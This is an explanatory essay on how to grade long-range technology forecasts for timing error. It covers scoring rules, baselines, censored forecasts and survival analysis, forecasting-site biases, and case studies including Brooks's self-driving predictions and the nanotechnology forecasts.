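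Mullins's researchers looked for at least two independent sources to establish what happened. When two sources gave slightly different years, such as 2001 and 2003, the researchers averaged them. They accepted a single source for 67 forecasts, mostly where one body, such as the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, was the recognised authority on the figures. They left about 325 of the 761 gradable forecasts unverified because they lacked time or good enough evidence. It is usually easier to document that something happened than that it didn't, so failures may be more common among the unverified forecasts.

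A senior analyst then checked each verdict. This catches mistakes, but a checker who has seen the first verdict may be inclined to accept it. Kott and Perconti had between four and ten experts rate each forecast independently, which shows where experts disagree. For the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned, six experts gave a 1, one gave 0.7 and one gave 0. In such cases, Kott and Perconti followed the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the experts who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

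Mullins's team also rated how much interpretation each verdict had needed, from 5 (none) to 1 (all interpretation). One forecast, about the energy used by automobiles, could be checked only by counting buses and trucks as automobiles. Of the 32 forecasts from *The Year 2000*, 12 needed no interpretation, 7 a little, 10 a moderate amount and 3 a lot. Dropping the last three would leave a success rate between 31% and 41%, depending on how many of them were successes, so those three make little difference. Also dropping the ten moderate cases would leave 19 forecasts, with between 0 and 12 successes. The book's result therefore depends heavily on moderate interpretation, and a careful reader would want to see the verdicts on those ten.

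The scores are most useful when a verdict looks absurd. In a 1964 study for the research institute RAND, Gordon and Helmer forecast that by 1984 the military would be using a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament". American soldiers had carried one, the bazooka, since 1942. Mullins's researchers thought Gordon and Helmer were unlikely to have predicted an existing weapon, so the researchers concluded that they were probably misreading the forecast and recorded a higher degree of interpretation. One of the outliers that Mullins removed from the statistical analysis is probably this forecast, since it dates from 1964, was due in 1984 and has an arrival year of 1942. That outlier counts as a failure with an error of 42 years.

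That error should have been a warning because it is larger than the forecast's 20-year horizon, which would mean the event happened before the forecast was made. Either the forecaster was badly informed or the grader misunderstood the forecast. Five of the 12 outliers have arrival years earlier than the forecast itself. In such cases, a grader should go back to the original text and, if it doesn't help, class the forecast as too vague to grade.

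The same RAND study forecast "general immunizations" against viral and bacterial diseases by 2000. If the term meant vaccines against individual diseases, the forecast was nearly a century late, because these had been available since the early 1900s. If it meant a single vaccine against whole classes of disease, the forecast still hasn't come true, and it will count as too early if such a vaccine is ever developed.

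### Brooks's scorecard

A forecaster can prevent many of these problems by writing forecasts with grading in mind. On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In his notation, "NET 2027" means no earlier than 2027, "BY 2031" means by 2031, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he takes to end in 2050 (Brooks, 2019). If the event comes before a NET date, he was too pessimistic and his forecast was late, and if it hasn't come by a BY date, he was too optimistic and his forecast was early. A prediction with both dates can be wrong in either direction.

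In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up well but had been "a little too optimistic" overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. In the summer of 2026 he judged seven more dates, some 18 months early because he thought the outcome was already clear. Six of the seven were "no earlier than" (NET) dates, and he counted all six as correct because the events hadn't happened and he expected they wouldn't happen before those dates. For example, he had predicted that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would come no earlier than 2028. After these judgments, 19 predictions remained open, none due before 2030.

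The seventh prediction, that private companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, was wrong. Virgin Galactic last flew in June 2024 and is building new vehicles, and in January 2026 Blue Origin paused its tourist flights for two years to work on landing people on the Moon. Brooks also thinks he may be wrong that a major city will ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, since he knows of no city, except perhaps Singapore, that has seriously considered it.

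His most disputable verdict concerns driverless taxis. He had predicted that no major American city would have a driverless service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo's San Francisco service looked much like that by 2024, which would make the forecast at least eight years too late. Brooks instead puts it in a category he calls "hemming and hawing", because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. He had already written in 2019 that a driverless car must have no human driver, even a remote one. But he concedes that Waymo's remote staff give high-level instructions and don't take over the steering.

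Brooks has since relaxed the requirement for another prediction, that driverless taxis will not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He now counts Waymo's service, which makes the prediction more likely to fail, but he still expects it to hold because Waymo planned to be in only ten cities by the end of 2026. If Waymo's service is driverless enough for that prediction, it should also count for the other prediction, and Brooks should record an error of at least eight years.

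The scorecard is also better at detecting pessimism than optimism, because a NET date can't fail by being too early, however long the event takes. Only one of the 18 predictions in the self-driving table has a BY date. Brooks predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027, and their share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He counts the prediction as correct but admits that the date was probably "wildly optimistic". He expected this problem in 2019, and said he might later use pale blue to mark NET dates that had passed years earlier without the event. His remaining spaceflight predictions are that people on Mars will use cargo landed ahead of them no earlier than 2032 and that a permanent colony will exist there no earlier than 2036. He now thinks both dates were far too optimistic, but expects to mark the predictions as "not wrong" when those years arrive.

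## Measuring how far off the date was

Once a grader has settled the year in which an event happened, the signed timing error is that year minus the forecast year, so it is positive for an early forecast. The absolute timing error is the same number without its sign. A forecast of a date three years after the event has a signed error of −3 years and an absolute error of 3 years. Mullins calls the two measures "signed temporal forecast error" and "temporal forecast error". Combining many errors into one figure is harder, as is grading a forecaster who spreads probabilities over many years instead of naming one.

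### Averages in years

The mean signed error shows whether a set of forecasts leans early or late, but large errors in opposite directions cancel out. In Mullins's sample, 25 fulfilled forecasts made by qualitative trend analysis had a mean signed error of only −0.42 years, but a mean absolute error of 7.3 years. Individual errors ran from 21 years late to 22.5 years early. The two means imply that the early forecasts missed by a combined 86 years and the late ones by 96.5.

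These averages leave out the 12 outliers, which all had errors of more than 23 years. One of them, a robotics forecast made in 1975 for 1995, also came from qualitative trend analysis and has an arrival year of 1961. Including it would move the mean signed error from −0.4 to −1.7 years. Leaving it out is defensible, because an arrival before the forecast was made suggests a misreading. But a cut-off based on the size of the error also removes forecasts that really were extremely early, and three of the 12 outliers were at least 25 years early. A test of whether forecasters are too early should exclude forecasts only for reasons other than the size of the error, such as vagueness, or report the result with and without the outliers.

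The mean can also make an unbiased forecaster look early. Hanna, the hypothetical fusion forecaster, had a median date of 2060 and an 80% range from 2038 to 2120. Suppose she makes the same forecast for many events, and those odds are exactly right. Half of the events happen before 2060 and half after. Because the forecasts start in 2026, no event can come more than 34 years before 2060, but some come a century after it, so the average arrival is around 2073. Her mean signed error is therefore about +13 years, while her median signed error is zero. When forecasters give the date by which they see a 50% chance, a grader should use the median error or count how many forecasts were early and how many late.

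### The 30% window

A four-year error is large for a five-year forecast but small for a fifty-year one. Mullins's success rule allows for this by accepting errors of up to 30% of the forecast's horizon in either direction. The table applies this rule and some alternatives to two forecasts made in 1990.

| Measure | Forecast for 2000, event in 2004 | Forecast for 2020, event in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
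| Signed timing error | +4 years | +8 years |
| 30% window | 1997–2003, so it fails | 2011–2029, so it succeeds |
| Error divided by horizon | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Logarithm of actual wait over forecast wait | ln(14/10) = 0.34 | ln(38/30) = 0.24 |

The forecast that was twice as far off in years counts as the success. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the reader wants to know. A company that built a factory for a product due in 2020 loses eight years of sales, so the error in years is the right measure for it. Someone who wants to know how well the forecaster judged the difficulty of the task should look at the error in proportion to the wait, and on that measure the longer-range forecast was better. The window measures only how often forecasts came close enough by a standard set beforehand.

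Mullins calls the 30% figure subjective and tried windows from 0%, where the event has to happen in the forecast year, to 100%. The comparison between forecasting methods and guesswork was fairly stable until the window grew or shrank by about 20%. Widening it made little difference to qualitative trend analysis, because those errors were either under a year or about twice the horizon. That stability makes 30% acceptable for comparing large groups of forecasts, but not for judging a single forecast near the edge of the window. If the event forecast for 2000 had happened in 2003 instead of 2004, the verdict would have changed from failure to success.

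When a forecaster gave a range of years, Mullins used that range as the window, which favours vague forecasters. If an event happens in 2019, a 1990 forecast of "2000 to 2020" counts as a success, but a 1990 forecast of 2010, the midpoint of that range, fails because its window runs from 2004 to 2016.

Dividing the error by the horizon keeps the size of the miss, but it treats early and late forecasts unequally. If an event takes twice as long as forecast, the relative error is +1, but if it takes half as long, the error is only −0.5. A forecaster who makes one mistake of each kind averages +0.25 and seems to forecast too early. With logarithms, the two errors are +0.69 and −0.69, which average zero. Logarithmic errors also convert back into a multiplier. The two errors in the table average 0.29, so the waits were typically about 33% longer than forecast.

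The logarithm is the best of these measures for testing whether some forecasters are earlier than others across different horizons, but it can exaggerate small misses at short range. If an event forecast for next year takes four years, the logarithmic error is 1.39, far larger than either error in the table, although the forecast is only three years off. The logarithm is also undefined if the event happened in the year the forecast was made or earlier. A grader should report the errors in years as well. All of these measures except the window agree on whether a given forecast was early or late, so if forecasters look early on one measure and late on another, a few large errors are probably responsible.

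### Forecasts spread over many years

Many forecasters now give probabilities instead of a single date, and these can't be graded just by subtracting one date from another. Mullins counted a probability of 60% or more as a prediction that the event would happen and one of 40% or less as a prediction that it wouldn't, and left out anything in between as a non-forecast. Read literally, this rule discards every statement like "a 50% chance by 2060". It also gives the same grade to a forecaster who said 65% and one who said 95%.

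A better method is to measure the share of the forecaster's probability that lay before the date the event happened. Statisticians call this the probability integral transform. If F(t) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event happening by year t, and it happens in year x, the share is F(x). A share of 0.5 means the event came at the forecaster's median date. If the first fusion plant sells electricity in 2080, Hanna's share is about 0.72, so the event would be later than her median but well inside her range.

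A well-calibrated forecaster's shares spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them above 0.9. Someone who is habitually early puts most of their probability on dates before the event happens, so their shares cluster near 1. If the events are independent, a calibrated forecaster would have five shares in a row above 0.7 only about 0.2% of the time. Five forecasts that all depended on the same rocket being ready would be closer to one forecast than to five independent ones.

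*Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) explains how to read a histogram of these shares. If it slopes up towards one end, the forecasts are biased in that direction. If the shares pile up at both ends, the ranges were too narrow, and if they bunch in the middle, the ranges were too wide. Readers can therefore use the histogram to distinguish a forecaster who is early from one who is merely too sure of the date. A histogram is too coarse for only a dozen or so graded forecasts, so it is better to plot the shares in order and compare them with a straight line.

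Doubt about whether the event will ever happen distorts the shares, just as it distorts 50% dates. Hanna and her colleague Tomas agree about when fusion would arrive, but Tomas is more doubtful that it ever will. If it arrives in 2080, their overall probabilities give Hanna a share of 0.70 and Tomas a share of 0.43. To measure timing alone, the grader should use the probabilities conditional on arrival, which give both of them 0.72. Events that haven't happened yet have no share and must be assessed separately.

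Flawed forecasts can still produce an even spread of shares. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts using an example from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which an imaginary expert assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are always too high, another's are always too low, and the third's are centred correctly but too wide. Every forecast was flawed, yet the combined histogram was nearly flat and the 90% ranges contained the outcome 89.5% of the time. The same could happen with a panel of technology forecasters in which the enthusiasts are always early and the sceptics always late. A grader should therefore group the forecasters by confidence and draw a separate histogram for each group, because pooling them can hide whether the most confident ones are too early.

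### Scoring the whole forecast

A score for ranking forecasters must reflect both whether their probabilities were accurate and how narrow a range of dates they covered. The probability a forecaster gave to the correct year is unsuitable as a score in a study of confidence, because forecasters can improve their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance that an event will happen in 2030 and a 40% chance that it will happen in 2031. If she reports those probabilities, she can expect an average score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If she claims to be certain of 2030, she can expect 0.60.

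A scoring rule is called proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by misreporting what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the use of these rules for assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology to work from the 1970s. Two of them suit forecasts of dates, and both are given here as penalties, so lower scores are better.

The logarithmic score is

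LogS = −ln f(x),

where f(x) is the probability per year that the forecast gave to the actual date x. A forecaster who put 20% on the correct year gets 1.61, and one who put 2% on it gets 3.91. Anyone who put zero on it gets an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) points out that the logarithmic score gives no credit for near misses. Suppose an event happens in 2004 and two forecasters each gave that year a 10% chance. One put the other 90% on 2003, and the other put it on 1994. Both get the same score, 2.30. The statistician José Bernardo defended this kind of scoring in 1979, arguing that only the probability close to the true value should count in judging a scientist's conclusions. Some atmospheric scientists disagreed and proposed scores that take distance into account.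 For technology dates the atmospheric scientists have the better case, because a plan made for 2003 needs little change if the event comes in 2004, whereas one made for 1994 would be ten years off.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does take distance into account. Its formula is

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{t ≥ x})² dt,

where 1{t ≥ x} is 0 before the event and 1 from then on. At each moment the grader compares the forecast probability that the event has happened by then with whether it has, squares the difference, and adds up the results over time. The forecaster who favoured 1994 had said that there was a 90% chance the event would already have happened, and for the ten years from 1994 to 2004 it hadn't. Each of these years adds 0.9² = 0.81, for a total of 8.1 years. The forecaster who favoured 2003 was wrong in this way for only one year and gets 0.81.

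The CRPS is measured in years, and for a forecaster who names a single date it equals the absolute timing error, so it can be used to compare people who gave probabilities with people who gave only a date. Someone who said "1994" would have scored 10, so the 10% that the other forecaster put on 2004 lowered the penalty by 1.9 years.

The next table shows how confidence in the date affects both scores. In 1950, three people give the same median date of 2000 for an event that happens in 2004, but their probabilities follow bell curves of different widths.

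| 80% range | Share of probability before 2004 | Logarithmic score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 to 2001 | Over 99.9% | 8.9 | 3.4 years |
| 1994 to 2006 | 79% | 2.8 | 2.4 years |
| 1974 to 2026 | 58% | 3.9 | 5.0 years |

All three forecasters were four years early, but the one with the range from 1994 to 2006 does best on both scores. The most confident forecaster does worst on the logarithmic score, and the vaguest does worst on the CRPS. A study that reported only one of the scores could therefore make confident forecasters look much better or worse than they are. Each forecaster's scores would be the same if the event had happened in 1996, so a grader still needs the shares to tell whether forecasts were too early.

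Forecasters often give only a range. Gneiting and Raftery recommend an interval score for these forecasts. It can be rescaled so that the penalty is the width of the range in years plus an extra amount for each year the event falls outside it. The extra amount is 10 per year for an 80% range and 20 for a 90% range. Hanna's range from 2038 to 2120 would get a penalty of 82 if fusion arrived in 2080 and 182 if it arrived in 2130. If she narrowed the range to 2050–2070, her penalty for an arrival in 2080 would rise to 120. When forecasters give a probability for each decade, the grader can use the ranked probability score, which scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* defines. Like the CRPS, this score adds up squared differences, taking them at the end of each decade.

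### Comparing with a naive forecast

An average error of six years can be judged only by comparing it with how a simple rule would have done on the same events. The two forecasts made in 1990 had errors of +4 and +8 years. A naive forecaster who says "in 20 years" about everything would have named 2010 both times, for errors of −6 and +18. The mean signed error is +6 years for both forecasters, but the mean absolute error is 6 years for the real forecaster and 12 for the naive one. The real forecaster was just as early on average but knew which event would come sooner. The mean signed error doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the average of the dates, not on which date belongs to which event.

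Mullins compared success rates with those of an "uninformed guess", which assumes the event is equally likely to happen in any of 59 years. The 59 years are the longest horizon in the sample, 36 years, plus the largest timing error allowed after removing outliers, 23 years. For a ten-year forecast, the 30% window covers seven calendar years, so a guess succeeds with probability 7/59, or 12%. The probability is 22% for a 20-year forecast and 32% for a 30-year forecast. Mullins averaged the probabilities for all horizons from 1 to 36 years and got 21%.

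The average is too low for this sample, which contains no forecasts with horizons under ten years. Averaging over 10 to 36 years gives 25%. The window also makes long forecasts easier to get right by luck, which a single average doesn't show. Forecasts with a ten-year horizon succeeded 34% of the time and those with horizons over 20 years 37% of the time, and Mullins concluded that no time frame was more accurate than another. But 34% is nearly three times the success rate of guessing at ten years, while 37% is near the top of the 23% to 38% range for guesses at 21 to 36 years. Relative to guessing, the ten-year forecasts showed much more skill. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), the earlier study on which Mullins's method builds, found that horizon was one of only two attributes out of nine with a statistically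 significant influence on accuracy. A baseline should therefore match the horizon of each forecast.

The baseline matters most for the forecasts that came from asking experts. Ten of these 58 succeeded, or 17%, which is below the 21% expected from guessing. Mullins concluded that all the methods were better than guessing, because a statistical test did not show that the experts were worse. That doesn't follow, since the result was equally consistent with the experts being no better than guessing. But the 21% may also be too high a baseline. It assumes that every event happens within the 59 years, whereas only 19 of the 58 expert forecasts had been fulfilled when Mullins graded them. A guesser who allowed for events that don't happen would succeed much less than 21% of the time, and the experts might then come out ahead. To tell whether they beat guessing, someone would first have to decide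 how likely an uninformed person would have thought the events were.

Weather forecasters commonly use more informative baselines, and Gneiting and colleagues describe two. A climatological forecast uses the historical record and ignores current conditions, while a persistence forecast assumes that conditions will stay as they were at the last observation. They tested persistence on wind speeds two hours ahead and called it "surprisingly skilful". For technology, the equivalent of a climatological forecast would use the spread of waiting times for earlier technologies that had reached the same stage, such as a working prototype. A persistence forecast for a quantity like the price of solar panels would assume that the price won't change, though a stronger baseline would assume that it keeps falling at the same rate.

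Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that the existing reviews of long-range forecasts all shared many limitations. One common limitation is the lack of a baseline to compare the forecasts with, so nobody can tell how difficult they were. A grader can often build a baseline afterwards, but only from information available when the forecast was made. A baseline for a 1990 forecast can use how long jet engines and transistors took to spread, but not how long smartphones took. The grader then scores the baseline on the same events with the same measure. If a forecaster's average CRPS is 6 years and the baseline's is 8, the forecaster's error is a quarter smaller than that of a naive forecast.

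## Handling events that have not happened yet

If a forecast event hasn't happened yet, the grader knows only the minimum timing error. Statisticians call these forecasts censored. Mishandling them can make forecasters look too late if the sample covers many events, or too early if it covers only one.

### The missing long delays

Suppose a forecaster in 2000 predicts that ten technologies will arrive in 2020. They actually arrive at five-year intervals, from 2005 to 2050. The errors (arrival year minus forecast year) range from −15 to +30 years and average +7.5, so the forecasts were too early on average. But a grader working in 2026 finds only five arrivals, with errors of −15, −10, −5, 0 and +5 years. These average −5, which makes the forecasts look too late. The grader's arrival dates are correct, but the five longest delays are missing because those technologies haven't arrived yet.

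| Year of grading | Arrivals so far | Mean signed error of those arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | −10 years |
| 2026 | 5 | −5 years |
| 2036 | 7 | 0 years |
| 2051 | 10 | +7.5 years |

Most of the expert forecasts in Mullins's sample had not come true when she graded them, so the average timing error for expert forecasts covers only the third that had.

The grader in 2026 can do better without waiting by calculating the smallest possible errors. Each missing technology will be at least six years behind its forecast date, so if all five arrive, the mean error of the ten forecasts will be at least +0.5 years. The median will be at least +5.5 years, because the fifth-smallest error is +5 and the sixth will be at least +6. Counting early and late forecasts is more informative still. All ten dates have passed, so the grader already knows that three forecasts were late, one was exactly right,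 and the other six were either too early or will never come true.

### Many forecasts of one event

The distortion goes the other way when many people forecast a single event, because until the event happens, a grader can judge only the forecasts that were too early. Suppose ten people writing in 2000 predicted different dates for the same invention, at five-year intervals from 2005 to 2050, and by 2026 it still doesn't exist. The five forecasts whose dates have passed were too early by at least 1 to 21 years. The other five may turn out to be far too late, but nobody can show that yet.

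If the invention then appears in 2027, the five cautious forecasts are 3 to 23 years late, and the mean error of all ten is −0.5 years. The group had almost no bias, yet for more than two decades its record contained only early forecasts. The record in 2026 would look the same if the invention were never going to appear. All ten forecasts also depend on the same event, so a lucky breakthrough in 2004 would have made them all late.

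Lists of missed deadlines for human-level AI can't include forecasts that were too late, because human-level AI doesn't exist yet. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) covers one failed prediction from each of 23 people, and all but one of them "aimed too soon". Eleven of the predictions are about general or superhuman AI. Someone who said in 1990 that such a machine would take until 2060 can't be on the list, however wrong that date turns out to be. The one person who was too pessimistic, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, had argued that computers couldn't play competent chess, and critics could prove him wrong because he lost to a chess program in 1967. Keenable calls the list a curated sample and not a census. It is good evidence that 22 particular people expected something too soon, but we can't use it to estimate what share of forecasters did.

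To learn whether forecasters are generally early, a grader needs forecasts of many different events, including events that came sooner than expected.

### Surprisingly-early bias

Collections of probability forecasts can mislead in a similar way. A forecasting website might ask whether something will happen by 2040. If it happens in 2025, the question closes and is recorded as a "yes". If it doesn't, the question can stay open until 2040. Someone who downloads the answered questions in 2026 therefore gets the early successes without the matching failures. Lehmann (2025) named and measured this effect in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*.

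Lehmann first simulated 100,000 events, with deadlines spread at random over a fixed period, and a forecaster who knew the exact probability that each event would happen by its deadline. He then graded the forecaster at ten points in that period, using only the outcomes known at each point. At the first nine, events had happened more often than forecast, so the forecaster's probabilities looked too low even though they were exact. The probabilities matched the frequencies only at the end, when every deadline had passed.

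He then looked for the effect in data from Metaculus, a website where people forecast for reputation points. The data covered 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 events whose outcomes were known by August 2024. Only 35 of the events had deadlines after that date. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. If they had not captured it by August 2024, the question would still have been open and so missing from the data. Including the 35 events raised the frequency of "yes" outcomes, for given forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. These events could only raise the frequency, because all 35 had happened, but the increase is large for 1.7% of the sample.

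Lehmann proposes excluding every forecast whose deadline falls after the data were collected, even if its outcome is known. For example, in 2008 the US Geological Survey published probabilities for earthquakes in California over the next 30 years. It gave less than a 10% chance of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 in an area where one of magnitude 7.1 struck in 2019. Under Lehmann's rule, nobody can grade these forecasts until 2038. A grader who can't wait could assume that the risk is the same every year, so a 10% chance over 30 years becomes about 3.8% over the first 11. Lehmann would prefer forecasters to give a probability for each year from the start, so that graders can compare forecasts with outcomes up to any date.

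The exclusion rule corrects success rates but not average errors in years. All ten technologies in the earlier example had the same forecast date, 2020, so in 2026 the rule would exclude none of them and the mean error would still be −5.

Removing the bias can also show that forecasters were too early. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) applied the exclusion rule to Metaculus and compared scheduled events, such as elections, with events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Among events given a 25% chance, 23.2% of the scheduled ones happened, compared with 17.1% of the unscheduled ones. Forecasters had expected too many of the unscheduled events to happen by their deadlines.

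They blame the timing of the rewards. Metaculus awards points once the outcome is known, so a forecast of an early event can be rewarded sooner than a forecast of a late one. They show mathematically that an impatient forecaster gains by reporting earlier dates than she believes. Suppose an event is equally likely at any moment in the next 20 years, and a forecaster receives her score when it happens and discounts future rewards at 5% a year. Her honest median is 10 years away, but she does best under the CRPS by reporting a median of about 7.6 years.

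Hoga and Lehmann balanced the two groups of questions by topic and compared each forecaster's results on one group with the same person's results on the other, so differences in topic or participants probably don't explain the gap. The evidence that these forecasts were too early is still stronger than the evidence for Hoga and Lehmann's explanation. Questions about unscheduled events are mostly about whether something will change, so people who overestimate change would produce the same gap even if they didn't care about points.

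### Keeping censored forecasts in the calculation

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Leaving those patients out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, uses each patient's record for as long as it lasts. Its most common tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. For forecasts, it estimates the share of events that have still not happened when the error reaches t years:

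S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all errors tᵢ up to t,

where dᵢ is the number of events that happened with an error of exactly tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number of forecasts that the grader could still observe at that error.

A grader checks eight forecasts at the end of 2025, all made at least ten years ahead. Four have come true, with errors of −4, +1, +3 and +8 years. The other four gave the dates 2024, 2020, 2015 and 2010, so their errors will be at least +2, +6, +11 and +16.

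| Signed timing error | Forecasts still observable | Events at this error | Estimated share still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 years | 8 | 1 | 7/8 = 87.5% |
| +1 year | 7 | 1 | 87.5% × 6/7 = 75% |
| +3 years | 5 | 1 | 75% × 4/5 = 60% |
| +8 years | 3 | 1 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

The number of observable forecasts drops from seven to five between the second and third rows because one forecast came true and the forecast for 2024 left the calculation. The 2024 forecast counted in the first two rows, but nobody can know yet whether its event will be three years overdue. The share of forecasts still unfulfilled falls below half at +8 years, so the estimated median error is +8 years. The median for the four fulfilled forecasts alone is +2 years.

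The method can't give information about delays that nobody has observed. In this example the curve stops at 40%, so it gives no mean error and can't show whether the remaining events will ever happen. With the ten technologies, the curve would stop at 50%, at an error of +5 years. The method also doesn't help with the single unbuilt invention, because the curve stays at 100% when no event has happened.

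It also assumes that the forecasts that drop out would have gone on to do about as well as those that remain. This is false if forecasters have improved since the 1990s, because the newest forecasts drop out first. Some technologies will also never arrive. Medical statisticians handle a similar problem, patients who will never relapse, with "cure models", which estimate the share of such patients separately from the timing of relapses in the rest. This is the same split as in the formula P(t) = p × G(t). But when the record covers only a few decades, a technology that will never arrive is hard to tell from one that will arrive very late.

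Lehmann considers the analogy with survival analysis imperfect. Survival analysis usually studies a population, such as patients or machine parts, whereas forecasts can concern unrelated events. Censoring also has several causes in medicine, such as a patient missing a follow-up, while a forecast is censored only because its outcome isn't known yet, which makes a grader's job easier. The lack of a common population is a serious objection to using the delays of past technologies to predict when fusion will arrive. It matters less when asking whether forecasters tend to be early, because the forecasts themselves are then the population, provided the grader selected them by a rule. The grader must still judge separately whether a new forecast resembles that population.

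### When "not yet" becomes "wrong"

If an event has not happened by the end of the tolerance window, the forecast's date is wrong, even if the event happens later. The claim that it will happen at all remains unresolved, sometimes permanently. According to CXO Advisory's summary of Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, experts whose predictions fail often say they were merely "off on timing". This can be true, but an expert can say it about any event that is still possible.

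Someone waiting for an overdue technology can become more doubtful that it will ever come and, without contradiction, think it more likely to come next year. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) analyses the same problem using a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and each drawer is equally likely. After four empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen to 67%, and after seven it is 33%. But the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% at the start to 17% after four and 33% after seven.

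Doubt about a forecast can grow very slowly as years pass without the event. In *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), a commenter imagines someone who is 90% sure that AI will arrive between 2000 and 2100, with every year equally likely. Eleven years without AI lower the probability only to 88.9%. By the same arithmetic, the probability wouldn't fall below 50% until 2089.

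When a predicted date passes without the event, a forecaster who was confident about the date should lose much more confidence that it will ever happen than one who was unsure of the date. Two people in 1999 might both be 95% sure that a technology will come. One gives it a 90% chance of coming by 2010 and a 5% chance of coming later, while the other gives 15% and 80%. If 2010 passes without it, the first should now think it only 50% likely ever to come, and the second should still think it 94% likely. The second forecaster can reasonably say that the technology is just late, but the first can say so only by admitting that the original probabilities were badly wrong.

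### Molecular nanotechnology

In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular nanotechnology, in which fleets of tiny programmable machines called assemblers would build objects molecule by molecule. At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked him when this would happen. Drexler disliked giving dates, according to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, but he replied that 15 years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications. In 1999, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that Drexler was now giving a "ballpark figure of 2013", and that his own guess was "no later than 2010". Yudkowsky expected the technology to be powerful enough to destroy the planet and thought it virtually certain that someone would deliberately misuse it.

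| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date | Signed error in 2026, if it ever comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1992 | 2007, "would not be surprising" | At least +19 years |
| Drexler, as reported by Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2013, "ballpark" | At least +13 years |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | 2010 at the latest | At least +16 years |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2025, most likely year | At least +1 year |

Kurzweil's date comes from a page by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded. The institute concedes that nobody is close to perfecting such a device, but it sees promising progress towards very limited prototypes. It also asks whether the technology always seems to be about 20 years away. The table has the same defect as any list of forecasts for a single event that hasn't happened, because a forecast made in 1999 for 2080 can't yet be proved wrong.

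The verdict also depends on which technology the grader has in mind. Edge's *MOLECULAR MANUFACTURING* points out that "nanotechnology" no longer means what it did when Drexler popularised it. A grader who accepts any product of nanometre-scale science can call the forecasts fulfilled, but Drexler and Yudkowsky were writing about assemblers. Drexler also said in a 1993 *Wired* piece, recorded in an Elon University database, that miniaturisation trends pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", with computing devices shrinking to molecular size. That forecast concerns a different event, so it needs its own criterion and row.

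Defenders of the nanotechnology forecasts can say that Drexler never promised a date. His phrase "would not be surprising" describes what is plausible, and a grader using a lexicon like Mullins's would probably leave it out. Defenders can also say that the basic idea has survived. The physicist Richard Feynman argued in 1959 that the laws of physics allowed atoms to be moved and positioned, and in 1989 researchers at IBM spelled out their company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Both count against the objection, raised by sceptics in the early 1990s, that atoms couldn't be held in place or moved about like bricks. Richard Smalley, a chemist who had helped discover the spherical carbon molecule called the buckyball, said in 1993 that he was "a fan" of Drexler. This doesn't show that assemblers are practical, but it makes "not yet" a more reasonable verdict than it would be for a perpetual motion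 machine.

Yudkowsky's forecast is harder to defend because it set a deadline. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists it among predictions that "resolved negatively", separately from others that may still prove right. The post acknowledges that Yudkowsky was only about 20 at the time, that he later disavowed everything he had written before 2003, and that its examples are cherry-picked. One reader replied that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting the weather, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". In this reader's view, most people with cleaner records have them because they never made a big claim.

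In later reflections on *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the critic answers that having original ideas and giving reliable probabilities are different skills. Someone may be the first to take an idea seriously because they are too confident. The critic also rejects a comparison with a silly school essay, since Yudkowsky had founded an organisation and spent years working on the danger. The reader has a good case for taking Yudkowsky's ideas seriously, but that does not make his date right. Under Mullins's 30% rule, an 11-year forecast for 2010 fails once 2013 has passed. The wider claim that assemblers will one day exist is still open, so a grader should record the date as missed and the wider claim as undecided.

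### A cut-off fixed in advance

An open verdict needs a time limit, because otherwise no forecast that a technology will arrive could ever count as a failure. A workable rule is to close a forecast when the wait reaches twice the length originally predicted. The grader then records "not fulfilled within twice the forecast wait", which doesn't imply that the technology is impossible. Under this rule, Yudkowsky's forecast closed in 2021. Drexler's 1992 forecast closed in 2022, if the grader accepts it as a forecast, and Kurzweil's stays open until 2045.

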